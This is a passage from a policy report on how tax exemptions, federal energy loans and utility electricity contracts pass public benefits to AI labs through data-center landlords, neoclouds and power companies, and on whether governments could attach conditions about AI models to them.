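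CoreWeave gave the landlord a springing guaranty, a promise to cover the subsidiary's obligations only if certain events occur. These include the end of the subsidiary's contract with its customer and a change to that contract that seriously harms the landlord's interests. The guaranty doesn't name the customer.

The landlord and the lenders therefore have a stake in the contract between CoreWeave's subsidiary and its customer. If a government later asked the companies to add a duty about AI models to that contract, the lenders might worry that the customer would leave or gain a new reason to stop paying. It would be easier to include the duty before the companies arranged the loan, when everyone could account for it in the price.

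### Why ownership of the chips matters

The owner of the chips normally gets both the sales-tax exemption and the federal depreciation deduction. Site Selection's *Data Centers Operating on Another Level* describes a 2025 North Dakota law that exempts computer equipment and software in qualified data centers from sales tax. At the state's 5 percent rate, the exemption saves $50 million on $1 billion of chips. At Ellendale the savings go first to CoreWeave, because it supplies the computers, while Applied Digital supplies the building.

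The exemption saved data center operators across North Dakota nearly $41 million in one year, on more than $800 million of equipment, according to MinotVoice's *Data center operations in North Dakota save nearly $41 million*. Those savings could rise quickly. At the expected cost of Microsoft's expansion at Abilene, about $38 million per megawatt, a 100-megawatt building and its contents would cost $3.8 billion.

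Landlords care about this exemption even though their tenants buy most of the equipment, because it makes a site cheaper for tenants and so can help a landlord fill its building or charge more rent. Applied Digital asked South Dakota for a similar exemption and called its planned 430-megawatt project there impossible without it, according to New Project Media's *Applied Digital 430 MW data center project’s progress hinges on South Dakota*. The exemption therefore gives a state some leverage over the landlord as well as the chip buyer.

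The federal deduction is available in every state. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full first-year deduction for equipment that companies acquire after January 19, 2025, if they would otherwise deduct its cost over 20 years or less. Chips and servers qualify because their ordinary deduction schedule is five years. A data center's shell doesn't qualify because its schedule is 39 years, but some of the electrical and cooling equipment inside may.

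The table below shows the ordinary five-year depreciation schedule for $1 billion of chips, using the 21 percent corporate tax rate and 8 percent interest. The schedule covers six tax years because the first counts as half a year.

| Tax year | Deduction ($ million) | Tax saved ($ million) | Value in the first year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 320.0 | 67.2 | 62.2 |
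| 3 | 192.0 | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 115.2 | 24.2 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 115.2 | 24.2 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 57.6 | 12.1 | 8.2 |
| Total | 1,000.0 | 210.0 | 184.0 |

A company that deducts the full $1 billion in the first year saves the same $210 million, but gets it all that year. The faster deduction is worth about $26 million, or 2.6 percent of the price of the chips. This is slightly less than it would be with equal yearly deductions, as in the simpler example, because the ordinary schedule allows more than half of the deduction in the first two years.

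The company needs taxable income to use the deduction, though. CoreWeave lost $656 million before tax in the first quarter of 2026. It recorded $84 million of income tax expense, but $79 million of that was deferred, which suggests it owed little tax at the time. A company can carry unused deductions forward, but it loses much of the benefit of taking them early. If it had no taxable income until the fourth year, the faster deduction on $1 billion of chips would be worth about $3 million instead of $26 million. This estimate ignores the rule that carried-forward losses can offset only 80 percent of a later year's taxable income.

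A company with losses may therefore do better to lease chips from a profitable company, which takes the deduction as their owner and can share some of the benefit by charging less for the lease. The same could apply to the financing vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. If the vehicle counts as the chips' owner for tax purposes, it or its investors get the deduction, and Anthropic benefits only if that makes its lease cheaper.

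CoreWeave's balance sheet has no separate line for sales-tax savings. When a state exempts $1 billion of chips from a 5% sales tax, the company records equipment that cost $1 billion instead of $1.05 billion. Investors can't tell from the accounts how much of the equipment was exempt or which customer used it.

### Direct awards to neoclouds

Some states also offer support that a neocloud would have to apply for. New Jersey created a $500 million tax-credit program for AI companies in 2024, with up to $250 million for a single project. CoreWeave is an obvious candidate because it has its headquarters in New Jersey and a joint venture to develop a data center campus there. The records of the New Jersey Economic Development Authority, which runs the program, would show whether CoreWeave or the joint venture has signed an agreement for a credit.

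CoreWeave is building its own data center in Pennsylvania to rely less on outside developers, according to Parameter's *CoreWeave CRWV stock drops as third quarter beat can't offset weak outlook*. A 2021 state law exempted equipment at certified data centers from sales tax. CoreWeave could benefit from public support for either the building or the chips at a site where it owns both. The state could then set conditions for the company that deals with an AI lab.

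Crusoe, which develops data centers and rents out chips, has a confirmed direct award, though from a county. Its project company, Haskell DC Owner, LLC, received a tax abatement from Haskell County, Texas. The county's *Tax Abatement Agreement* anticipates that lenders and investors may acquire interests in the project or the company. A county that wanted a lasting promise about AI models would need to make sure the promise survived such a sale.

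Ellendale has received a different kind of public help. The North Dakota Department of Commerce's *Applied Digital* describes introductions, planning and coordination, but no cash award. According to KFGO, the state also created a program with Applied Digital and a private developer to help finance 20 new homes in the city. Housing makes it easier to staff the data center, so CoreWeave may benefit too, but its lease has no formula that would lower its rent as a result.

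### From New York's public power to Anthropic

A state benefit may reach Anthropic through TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in western New York. In 2022, when the site was a bitcoin mine, TeraWulf agreed to buy up to 90 megawatts there for ten years from the New York Power Authority, a state-owned power company. TeraWulf has since leased more than 360 megawatts at the campus to Fluidstack, and Google is backing part of Fluidstack's obligations. Fluidstack is also Anthropic's partner for data centers in New York and Texas.

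The last link is an inference, because Anthropic's announcement of the partnership named the two states but not the sites. Anthropic is the tenant in TeraWulf's Kentucky lease, which is firmer evidence of a connection, but that lease doesn't involve New York's power.

The public benefit is also uncertain. The Power Authority owns the large hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, but it also buys electricity on the market and resells it, so a contract with it doesn't guarantee cheap hydropower. If the contract saved $10 per megawatt-hour, the saving on 90 megawatts running all year would be about $7.9 million. Fluidstack would get that saving if it paid the actual cost of power, as CoreWeave does at Ellendale. Anthropic would get it only if its contract with Fluidstack also passed on the actual cost of power.

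The authority normally asks for commitments on jobs and investment in return for such power. TeraWulf, as the buyer, would be bound by those commitments. A duty about AI models would reach Anthropic only if two further contracts had flow-down clauses passing it on.

### The price that the lab pays

None of these filings gives the price that a lab pays for a particular set of chips. OpenAI's $22.4 billion commitment to CoreWeave is a maximum total for several deals. To calculate a price from it, an analyst would need to know how many chips it covers, which models they are and how long OpenAI can use them.

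Even someone who knew the price couldn't tell from it whether a public benefit had lowered it. They would need evidence of what CoreWeave would have charged without the benefit, such as a similar contract at a site with no exemption, or a clause that adjusts the price when taxes change. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as sold out (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*), so the company had little commercial reason to offer discounts. It could have used a tax saving to pay interest or buy more chips instead.

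## Federal loans for reactors and utilities: the loan records

CoreWeave borrows from private lenders, which charge it for the risk that its customers will leave or stop paying. Companies that own power plants and power lines can borrow more cheaply from the federal government. Since October 2025 the Department of Energy has closed or announced more than $40 billion of such loans, citing the needs of AI to justify some of them. Most of the borrowers deal with AI labs only through other firms or not at all.

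### How the loan office works

The department lends through its Office of Energy Dominance Financing, formerly the Loan Programs Office, under the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In its early years the office backed a $465 million loan to the carmaker Tesla and lost $528 million on Solyndra, a failed solar manufacturer, according to Utility Dive.

The recent power loans rely on Section 1706 of the act, which Congress added in 2022 for projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions. Congress dropped the emissions requirement in July 2025. According to POWER Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History*, a project now qualifies if it revives or replaces energy infrastructure that has stopped operating, gets more out of infrastructure that is still running, or helps keep the grid reliable. None of these criteria concerns how the buyer uses the electricity. The office can issue up to $250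 billion of guarantees under this section until September 2028.

Officials call the same deal a loan or a guarantee because it is usually both. The Federal Financing Bank, a government lender inside the Treasury, provides the money, and the Energy Department guarantees repayment, so taxpayers carry the risk whichever term officials use.

The office normally first makes a conditional commitment, which is an offer subject to further checks, and the two sides later close the loan by signing binding agreements. The borrower must spend the money on the approved project, meet conditions before each withdrawal and repay with interest. Federal law also requires contractors and subcontractors on the construction work to pay locally prevailing wages. Under the 2022 text of Section 1706, electric utilities were to assure the department that they would pass any financial benefit on to their customers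 or the communities they serve.

The wage rule shows that a federal loan can impose duties on companies that never signed it. But a borrower has much less power over a customer like Microsoft, whose payments it needs, than over the contractors it hires and can refuse to pay.

### Crane and the Microsoft contract

Exelon closed Unit 1 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 2019 because it was losing money. Unit 2 had partly melted down in 1979. Constellation split from Exelon in 2022. In September 2024, after Microsoft agreed to buy Unit 1's power for 20 years, Constellation announced that it would restart the reactor. It renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and expected to spend about $1.6 billion on the restart.

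Fourteen months later, on November 18, 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025) announced a $1 billion loan for the 835-megawatt reactor, more than 60 percent of the expected cost. Constellation can draw the money until September 15, 2030, and must repay it by November 2055, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The interest rate on each withdrawal will be 0.375 percentage points above the rate on Treasury bonds of similar maturity, according to Constellation's *Debt and Credit Agreements*, a note in its 2025 annual report.

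The loan is unsecured, so the government holds no collateral. Constellation backs it with its full credit and balance sheet, according to the Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page on Crane. Because Constellation was such a strong borrower, the office committed to the loan and closed it in a single step for the first time. Outsiders therefore had no period between commitment and closing in which to see the proposed terms and ask for others.

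Constellation had not borrowed any of the money when it filed its annual report in early 2026, but work on the reactor went ahead. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the loan office found in September 2026 that the restart would have no significant environmental impact. Constellation was still seeking an exemption and three license amendments from the commission. Its chief executive expects the restart in the second half of 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*.

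The Crane reactor will feed PJM, the regional grid, which serves homes and factories as well as data centers. Microsoft is buying the output to match the electricity its data centers consume. On its project page, the department promises that Crane will be "powering data centers" and "helping to win the AI race", but the published accounts don't tie the reactor to a particular data center, so nobody could use them to trace its electricity to a particular model.

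The published terms of the loan also place no duty on Microsoft, the buyer of the power, or on the labs that use its computers. They cover the amount, the interest rate, the dates and Constellation's credit. The full agreement may contain other promises by Constellation, but Microsoft isn't the borrower and had agreed to buy the power long before the loan closed.

To impose a duty on an outside lab, the department would need Constellation to add a flow-down clause to its contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft to add one to its contract with the lab. Apart from the legal limits on loan conditions, Constellation would have to reopen the 20-year contract that made the restart worthwhile. It would be unlikely to risk that contract for a lower interest rate, especially while it could still turn down the federal money and sell bonds instead.

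### What cheaper interest is worth

Suppose private investors would charge Constellation one percentage point more than the government does. On $1 billion, the federal loan would save it $10 million a year for as long as it owed the full amount. If the reactor runs at 90 percent of its capacity over the year, the saving on each unit of electricity is:

- Yearly output: 835 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 6.58 million megawatt-hours
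- Saving: $10 million ÷ 6.58 million = about $1.50 per megawatt-hour

An interest saving of one percentage point is a reasonable assumption. In January 2026 Constellation sold 40-year bonds at 5.875 percent interest. If the matching Treasury rate is 4.5 percent when Constellation draws the federal loan, it will pay 4.875 percent, one point less. At a Treasury rate of 5 percent, it would save only half a point. This comparison slightly overstates the saving, because investors usually want more interest on a 40-year bond than on 30-year debt like the federal loan.

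The $10 million saving goes to Constellation first. The company said the loan would lower "Constellation's cost of financing", according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation secures USD1 billion loan for reactor restart*. Microsoft would share in the saving only if its price depended on Constellation's borrowing costs. The price isn't public, but the companies agreed on their deal before the loan existed. If they fixed the price then, the loan doesn't lower what Microsoft pays. Constellation sells Crane's power under a private contract, so no utility regulator sets the price to match Constellation's costs.

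Even if the full saving were passed on to a lab, it would barely matter. A lab running one megawatt of computers all year would save about $13,000. At the average rate of CoreWeave's first two Ellendale leases, the space for those computers would cost about $1.9 million a year, excluding chips, so the saving is 0.7 percent of the rent. A lab is unlikely to change how it tests or releases models to keep that saving.

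A lab might gain far more from the reactor running at all, because a power shortage can hold up an entire data center. But little suggests that Crane's restart depended on the loan. Constellation had already committed to the project, and in June 2025 it moved its target up from 2028 to 2027 after PJM agreed to connect the reactor early. It also had a $7 billion credit line by the time the loan closed, though part of it became available only in January 2026. The loan probably made the restart cheaper for Constellation without bringing Microsoft any more power.

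### Palisades, a reactor for rural cooperatives

The 800-megawatt Palisades reactor in Michigan is about the same size as Crane, and its owner also has a federal loan to restart it. Entergy closed the plant in May 2022 and transferred it to Holtec, a nuclear services company, for dismantling, but Holtec then decided to restart it. In September 2024, under President Biden, the department finalized a loan guarantee of up to $1.52 billion for the plant.

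The Trump administration restructured or canceled more than $83 billion of the commitments it inherited, but it kept disbursing the Palisades loan. Holtec had received $491 million in six installments by September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Approves Sixth Loan Disbursement to Restart the Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025).

Two nonprofit power suppliers to rural cooperatives will buy all of the plant's output. Wolverine Power Cooperative in Michigan will take 54 percent and Hoosier Energy in Indiana 46 percent, both for 30 years, according to RE Magazine's *Wolverine and Hoosier Make History With Palisades Restart Project* (2025). The *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2025) from the Agriculture Department's Rural Utilities Service names the same two buyers but gives Wolverine up to two-thirds, apparently based on the original 2023 contract. The finding calls that contract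 the "economic impetus" for the restart.

Little of this power appears to be meant for AI. Hoosier expects data centers to want to build in its area, but it requires any customer above 50 megawatts to obtain its own generating capacity and pay the full cost of its service. Hoosier says it adopted this policy to protect its existing members from the cost and risk (Hoosier Energy, *Data centers affordability in focus at annual meeting*, 2026). A new reactor's worth of electricity on the regional grid may still help data centers indirectly by making power less scarce, but it would help every other customer in the same way.

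Palisades had not restarted by the end of November 2026, almost a year after Holtec's original target. Workers began loading fuel in late August but stopped in September when a fuel assembly tilted out of position. They have since loaded all 204 assemblies and closed the reactor vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The plant is now in cold shutdown, meaning its cooling water is below 200 degrees Fahrenheit and at normal air pressure. Holtec must still test its safety systems, heat and pressurize the coolant, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Its contract calls for power by March 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades* (2026).

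The department now lists both reactors under its Energy Dominance Financing Program, although the Palisades loan closed ten months before Congress gave the program its present form. The program's name therefore doesn't show whether a loan supports AI. Crane's connection to AI comes from Microsoft's contract to buy its power. If Microsoft had bought Palisades' power instead, and the cooperatives had bought Crane's, the department could have made the same two loans, and people would now call Palisades the AI project.

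Palisades also seems to have needed federal help more than Crane did. A Holtec manager told RE Magazine that long-term revenue was "absolutely essential" to closing the loan, and Wolverine's chief executive said that Holtec had to line up genuine buyers as a condition of the process. The buyers mattered to the department because Holtec would repay the loan with their money. A lender in that position could also ask for particular terms in the power contract before anyone signs it, and would have more leverage than the department had over Constellation, which could borrow elsewhere and already had its buyer.

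The Agriculture Department funded Palisades' buyers directly, awarding Wolverine about $650 million and Hoosier nearly $677 million to help them buy clean power, though Hoosier's award also covers 250 megawatts of solar. *Michigan co-op wins subsidy for costly electricity from Palisades nuclear plant* (Samilton, 2024) reports that Wolverine planned to use the money to keep its customers' bills down, because power from Palisades costs more than power from gas or renewables.

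Spread over 30 years, Wolverine's grant comes to about $6.30 for each megawatt-hour Wolverine buys. A one-point interest saving on Holtec's full loan would be worth $2.40 per megawatt-hour, though Holtec is a riskier borrower than Constellation, so it probably saves more than one point. The grants also gave the government a contract with the companies that use or resell the power. If the government wanted a promise from Microsoft, an agreement with Microsoft would be more direct than a loan to Constellation.

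### The largest loans go to utilities

Reactor restarts account for a small part of the lending. In February 2026 the Department of Energy closed $26.5 billion of loans to two subsidiaries of Southern Company, the largest package in the department's history. Georgia Power can borrow $22.4 billion and Alabama Power about $4.1 billion, for roughly 30 years. They can withdraw the money until September 2033. The loans will help pay for more than 200 projects, including 5.3 gigawatts of new gas plants, license renewals and upgrades for 6.3 gigawatts of nuclear power, and about 1,300 miles of transmission and grid work, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Lowering Electricity Costs in Georgia and Alabama* (2026).

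Southern had told investors six days earlier that it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of new demand from large customers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and the developer Compass Datacenters. Its $81 billion investment plan depends on that growth. The department presented the loans mainly as a way to lower household bills.

American Electric Power (AEP), a utility group, has two of these loans. In October 2025 its transmission subsidiary received a loan guarantee of about $1.6 billion to rebuild power lines. In July 2026 AEP Texas closed a loan of up to $3.26 billion for roughly 100 transmission projects, which Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, tied to demand from data centers. AEP Texas has agreements supporting up to 41 gigawatts of potential new demand, according to Walton (2026), in *DOE closes up to $3.26B loan to AEP Texas*. Meeting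 that demand would take the output of nearly fifty reactors the size of Crane, but many of the customers behind those agreements may never build.

In October 2026 the department announced another $10.1 billion in loans for Constellation and Alliant Energy, a utility in Iowa and Wisconsin. Alliant's share is $5.1 billion, which leaves about $5 billion for Constellation. *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW* (Walton, 2026) reported that both companies could use the money to increase the output of existing plants.

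| Borrower | Date | Maximum loan | Purpose | Known link to AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtec | September 2024 | $1.52 billion | Restart Palisades | None; rural cooperatives buy the power |
| AEP's transmission subsidiary | October 2025 | About $1.6 billion | Rebuild power lines | General growth in demand |
| Constellation | November 2025 | $1 billion | Restart Crane | 20-year contract with Microsoft |
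| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | February 2026 | $26.5 billion | Gas, nuclear and grid projects | Southern's contracts with Google, Meta, Microsoft and others |
| AEP Texas | July 2026 | $3.26 billion | Transmission lines | Possible new large customers |
| Alliant | October 2026 | $5.1 billion | Power generation and reliability | None confirmed |
| Constellation | October 2026 | About $5 billion | Can cover upgrades of existing plants | Possibly a 20-year contract with Google |

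The department estimates that Southern will save over $300 million a year in interest once it has borrowed the full amount. That is 1.1 percent of the loan amount each year, close to the saving assumed for Crane. The department also expects customers to save $7.3 billion, which equals about 24 years of the interest saving. It seems to assume that customers will get nearly all of the interest saving.

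State regulators decide how utilities recover their costs from customers, so they will largely determine how households and data centers share the savings. Even if data centers and other large customers got the whole $300 million, they would save only $3.40 per megawatt-hour on 10 gigawatts of constant demand. Their actual share should be much smaller, because the two utilities also serve millions of homes and businesses.

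Southern negotiates its large contracts one by one and prices them to recover at least the full extra cost of serving each customer, including the cost of capital. Cheaper federal loans lower that minimum price, but Southern can charge more than the minimum. Customers that signed before February 2026 may already have fixed prices in their contracts.

### When the borrower sells to an AI developer

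Some newer deals link a federal borrower much more directly to a frontier lab. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) reports that on October 7, 2026, Google agreed to buy power for 20 years from upgrades that will add 890 megawatts at 11 Constellation reactors. Google develops frontier models itself, so only one contract separates Constellation, the borrower, from the company that controls the models.

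The new $5 billion loan could pay for these upgrades, but this isn't confirmed. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the deal at $4.3 billion. If the government lent all of that at one percentage point below the market rate, Constellation would save $43 million a year, or about $6 per megawatt-hour. That is four times the saving per megawatt-hour at Crane, because the upgrades cost much more per megawatt than the restart. The department announced the loan only three weeks after Google signed, so the companies may have expected cheap federal money when they agreed on a price.

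OpenAI could also become a direct customer of a federal borrower if Georgia Power starts supplying OpenAI's planned Effingham County campus in 2028, as expected. Georgia Power will still be able to draw federal loan money then, subject to conditions it has already accepted. The department could withhold a payment if Georgia Power broke one of those conditions, but it could add a condition about OpenAI's models only if Georgia Power agreed or the loan contract already allowed it.

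## Electricity contracts: the records of utility regulators

State regulators decide who pays when a data center adds to a utility's costs, just as they will largely decide who benefits from Georgia Power's cheap federal loans. In most states the regulator is a public utility commission, and its records can show which company signed the contract for a data center's electricity and what that company promised in return.

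### How a data center's costs reach household bills

A utility that owns the local wires has a monopoly, so a commission sets its prices. The commission starts with the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may collect from its customers in a year:

- Revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is what the utility has invested in power plants, lines and other equipment, minus depreciation. At an allowed return of 7 percent, a new $100 million substation earns $7 million in its first year for the utility's lenders and shareholders. Utilities generally earn no profit on fuel, so they have a reason to seek large customers that require new equipment.

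The commission then divides the revenue requirement among classes of customers, such as households and factories. In principle, each class should pay the costs it causes, but experts disagree about how to measure those costs.

Suppose the substation serves one data center and adds $12 million to the revenue requirement in its first year, including depreciation and taxes. If the commission assigns the whole cost to the data center, other customers pay nothing for it. If it divides the cost by electricity use, and the data center uses 20 percent of the utility's power, the data center pays $2.4 million and everyone else pays $9.6 million. If 800,000 households pay half of the $9.6 million, each pays $6 that year.

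The data center's bills also help pay for the plants and lines the utility already had. If the bills contribute $15 million a year to those costs, other customers gain $5.4 million even when they share the cost of the substation. But if the utility gives the data center a $10 million discount to win its business, other customers can lose $4.6 million.

Utilities usually offer such discounts in a special contract, with prices and terms negotiated with one large customer. Ordinary customers pay under a tariff, which sets the same terms for a whole class of customers. If a special contract doesn't cover the cost of serving the large customer, the utility can try to recover the shortfall from its other customers in its next rate case, the proceeding in which the commission resets the utility's prices.

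### What the Harvard study found

*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), from Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, is the main study of these contracts. It reviews nearly 50 state proceedings about data centers' electricity rates, 40 of which concerned special contracts. It examines how commissions reached their decisions but does not measure changes in bills.

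They found that commissions frequently approved special contracts in short orders with little analysis, and routinely let utilities keep the terms confidential. Few outsiders took part, since a household has little at stake in any one contract. As a result, the commission often had only the utility's calculation to rely on. Commissioners were also under political pressure to approve projects that a governor had already announced.

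Costs can also shift through the regional grid. In December 2023 the grid operator PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, partly because of data center growth in Virginia. It assigned about 10 percent of the cost to utilities in Maryland, where households pay on average 66 percent of transmission costs. Maryland households would therefore pay about $330 million, though much of the new demand came from another state.

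A third route is for a data center to connect directly to a power plant and avoid the utility's delivery charges. Exelon estimated that one such arrangement would shift $58 million to $140 million in costs onto other customers. Constellation and other plant owners disputed this, arguing that other customers would only miss out on a saving they might have had if the data center had joined the grid.

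The study's clearest evidence of a deliberate cost shift comes from a case outside the data center industry. Duke Energy gave a large customer a discount worth $325 million, and its internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The documents became public only because a competing power plant developer sued Duke under antitrust law. The case shows that a utility can have both the motive and the means to shift costs, but not that data center contracts work the same way.

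Martin and Peskoe couldn't settle that question because the prices in many of the contracts are secret. Even with the prices, they would have needed a way to isolate the cost of serving one customer. They acknowledged that a data center could instead be overpaying, but thought a utility would struggle to attract customers by overcharging them.

Utilities reply that data centers lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. AEP's Ohio utility says its data center customers will pay their "fair share" of the upgrades they need, according to Mahoning Matters. The substation example shows that bills can fall this way, depending on the price and on whether the data center uses as much power as the utility forecast.

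### The DTE contracts for an OpenAI site

Oracle and OpenAI are developing a 1,383-megawatt Stargate data center in Saline Township, Michigan, with the developer Related Digital. In October 2025 the local utility, DTE Electric, asked the state commission to approve two special contracts for the site, one for power and one for batteries. Green Chile Ventures LLC, an Oracle subsidiary, signed both as the customer, and OpenAI is not a party to either.

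The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) lists the main terms. Green Chile must stay for at least 19 years and pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand, even if it uses less. If it closes the site early, it owes up to ten years of those minimum payments. It must also pay for 1,383 megawatts of batteries over 15 years. DTE will own and operate the batteries, and Green Chile will receive whatever they earn in the wholesale market.

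Commissioner Shaquila Myers put the minimum payments for terminating the contracts at $2.3 billion for power and $3.9 billion for batteries, according to the commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2025). The battery termination payment is close to what the batteries themselves may cost. In its *Order* (2026) on the first 332 megawatts of batteries, the commission recorded a cost of $14.40 per kilowatt per month. At that rate, all 1,383 megawatts would cost about $239 million a year, or $3.6 billion over 15 years.

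Green Chile must back its payments with a parent company's guarantee and, depending on its credit, a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. If the grid runs short of power, DTE must cut off the data center before any other customer.

The commission approved the contracts in December 2025 on the condition that DTE, not its other customers, would pay any costs that Green Chile failed to cover. DTE accepted the conditions in January.

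The Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club are challenging the approval in court. Their *Brief of Appellants* (2026) uses DTE's testimony to add up the costs of connecting the site. A new substation will cost $300 million, of which the property's owner is advancing $40 million. DTE plans to add the other $260 million to its rate base and to recover $200 million for transmission upgrades through a surcharge on all customers. Together these initially add about $65 million to the yearly revenue requirement.

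DTE expects the data center's payments to more than make up for this. It forecast that the net benefit to other customers would rise from near zero in 2026 to almost $300 million in 2029. Outsiders can't check the forecast because DTE showed the full contracts and its financial model to the commission only on a read-only website. The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, said staff could test the assumptions and reproduce the results. The three groups objected that a read-only copy doesn't let anyone use the model's formulas to check its calculations.

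Even if the forecast is right, some customers could pay more. Some businesses buy electricity from another supplier and pay DTE only to deliver it. DTE projects that delivery charges will rise and power charges will fall, so these businesses would pay the increase without getting the saving.

The commission approved the contracts in about seven weeks without a contested case, a formal proceeding in which opponents can question witnesses. Michigan law allows this if a contract won't raise the cost of service for other customers. In March 2026 the commission refused to reopen the case, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). The attorney general has also appealed.

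The collateral is also in dispute. Six weeks before the DTE decision, the commission had told another utility, Consumers Energy, to require cash or a letter of credit from large data centers by default. It declined to make a parent guarantee a standard option because it couldn't know how creditworthy future customers would be. Commissioner Katherine Peretick said the amount of collateral in the DTE contracts far exceeded the Consumers standard. But a larger guarantee is worth little if the guarantor can't pay, and the groups noted that two rating agencies had given Oracle a negative outlook.

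DTE's promise to cover any shortfall should protect households if the commission enforces it. But the groups argue that the commission never explained how it would enforce the promise, and that DTE reworded the main condition when accepting it. DTE must report each year on whether the expected benefit has occurred, but it may file the report under seal. Researchers may therefore be unable to measure the contracts' effect on bills even after the data center opens.

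### AEP Ohio's tariff for every large data center

Martin and Peskoe recommend replacing special contracts with tariffs, which commissions review in public and can revise in later rate cases. Ohio has done this for data centers served by AEP Ohio. According to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*, the utility had stopped making new agreements with data centers in central Ohio while it studied the grid's capacity, and it proposed the tariff in May 2024.

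The case produced two rival settlements. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others signed one, according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*. The other's supporters included a manufacturers' group and electricity retailers. In July 2025 the commission voted 5–0 to approve AEP Ohio's settlement, with a small change to the collateral terms.

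The tariff applies to new data centers above 25 megawatts. They must pay for up to 85 percent of their contracted capacity even if they don't use it, compared with 65 percent before, according to the law firm Vorys. This obligation lasts up to 12 years, POWER Magazine reported. Customers must also post more collateral and pay a fee if they leave early. The tariff binds whichever company signs for service at a site, whether that is a landlord, a cloud company or a lab.

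| Arrangement | Customers covered | Length | Minimum payment | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTE's standard rate | New customers of 1 MW or more | 5 years | At least 50% of contracted demand | No explicit exit payment |
| DTE's special contracts | Green Chile Ventures | At least 19 years | 80% | Exit payment; parent guarantee and possibly a letter of credit |
| Consumers Energy's tariff | Customers of 100 MW or more | At least 15 years | 80% | Exit fee; cash or a letter of credit by default |
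| AEP Ohio's tariff | New data centers above 25 MW | Up to 12 years | Up to 85% | Exit fee; more collateral than before |

Demand fell sharply once companies had to commit money. AEP Ohio had reported 30,000 megawatts of interest from data centers, but customers signed for only 5,642 megawatts under the tariff, according to WOWO, a radio station. The utility sees this as proof that the tariff screens out speculative projects. That could be true even if the forecasts were also inflated, as the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) argues. The association reports that commission staff found AEP Ohio had counted some data center demand more than once.

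The tariff may not cover most of the growth. AEP Ohio expects about 18,000 megawatts of data centers by 2035, with more than 12,000 megawatts of that under contracts signed before the tariff took effect. Those data centers may be exempt from the tariff's stricter terms.

Customers of other utilities also have less protection. Neighboring utilities told the commission that PJM could charge them part of the cost of transmission lines AEP Ohio built for data centers that never opened. The minimum payments would go to AEP Ohio.

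Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft challenged the tariff along with the manufacturers, and the commission rejected the challenge, according to News From The States. The manufacturers then appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, as the association announced in *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025). They argue that the tariff unfairly discriminates against customers that use a lot of power.

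### Whether regulators could set terms about AI models

Utility commissions already approve the kind of long, expensive commitment that a condition on AI models would need. Green Chile could owe billions of dollars if it ended its electricity contract early, and the guarantee makes a parent company responsible for the debt.

But a commission can regulate only what state law allows. Michigan's commission has authority over rates and the terms of utility service, but not over a data center's location or water use. Peretick told the public that the commission couldn't consider "the merits of AI generally" in the DTE case. A requirement to test a model before release would have even less to do with electricity service than water use does.

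Two other rules make it hard to attach safety conditions to electricity service. Michigan utilities must serve customers in their territory that want power, so DTE couldn't simply refuse a lab whose safety practices it disliked. Commissions must avoid undue discrimination, which makes it hard to treat two customers differently if they cost the same to serve. In 2024 federal regulators rejected a utility's special class for cryptocurrency companies because the utility hadn't shown that these companies posed a greater financial risk than other customers of similar size. A commission would have the same trouble justifying a higher rate for a lab that didn't publish its safety tests.

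Regulators can more easily justify a condition that protects the grid. Martin and Peskoe suggest serving new data centers only if they agree to reduce their power use when the system is under strain. Such a rule could interrupt model training. It would affect OpenAI even without a flow-down clause, because its computers would lose power whether or not it had agreed to the rule. But the commission would be responding to a power shortage and would have no say over which models OpenAI trained or released.

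In Indiana, Google itself is the customer in a contract with AEP's local utility, and the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) has authority to review it. The commission wouldn't need a landlord or cloud company to pass a condition on to Google, but it would still need legal authority to impose one.

A state legislature could provide that authority. Michigan already requires utilities to get 60 percent of the electricity they sell from renewable sources by 2035, and DTE must include its sales to the Saline Township data center in that total. Kansas lets its commission consider jobs, economic development and tax revenue when it reviews a special rate. Legislators could add duties about AI models to such laws, though they might prefer to give the job to an agency that knows about AI.

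A new law could set terms for future contracts or change a tariff at the next rate case. Applying the law to Green Chile's existing contracts would be harder, because they run for at least 19 years and Oracle could argue that the state was changing a deal it had already approved.

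## Who ends up with the money: theory and estimates

Leases, loan records and rate cases show which company receives a public benefit first, but rarely who keeps it, because companies can respond by changing the prices they charge each other. Economists call the final division of a tax or subsidy its incidence.

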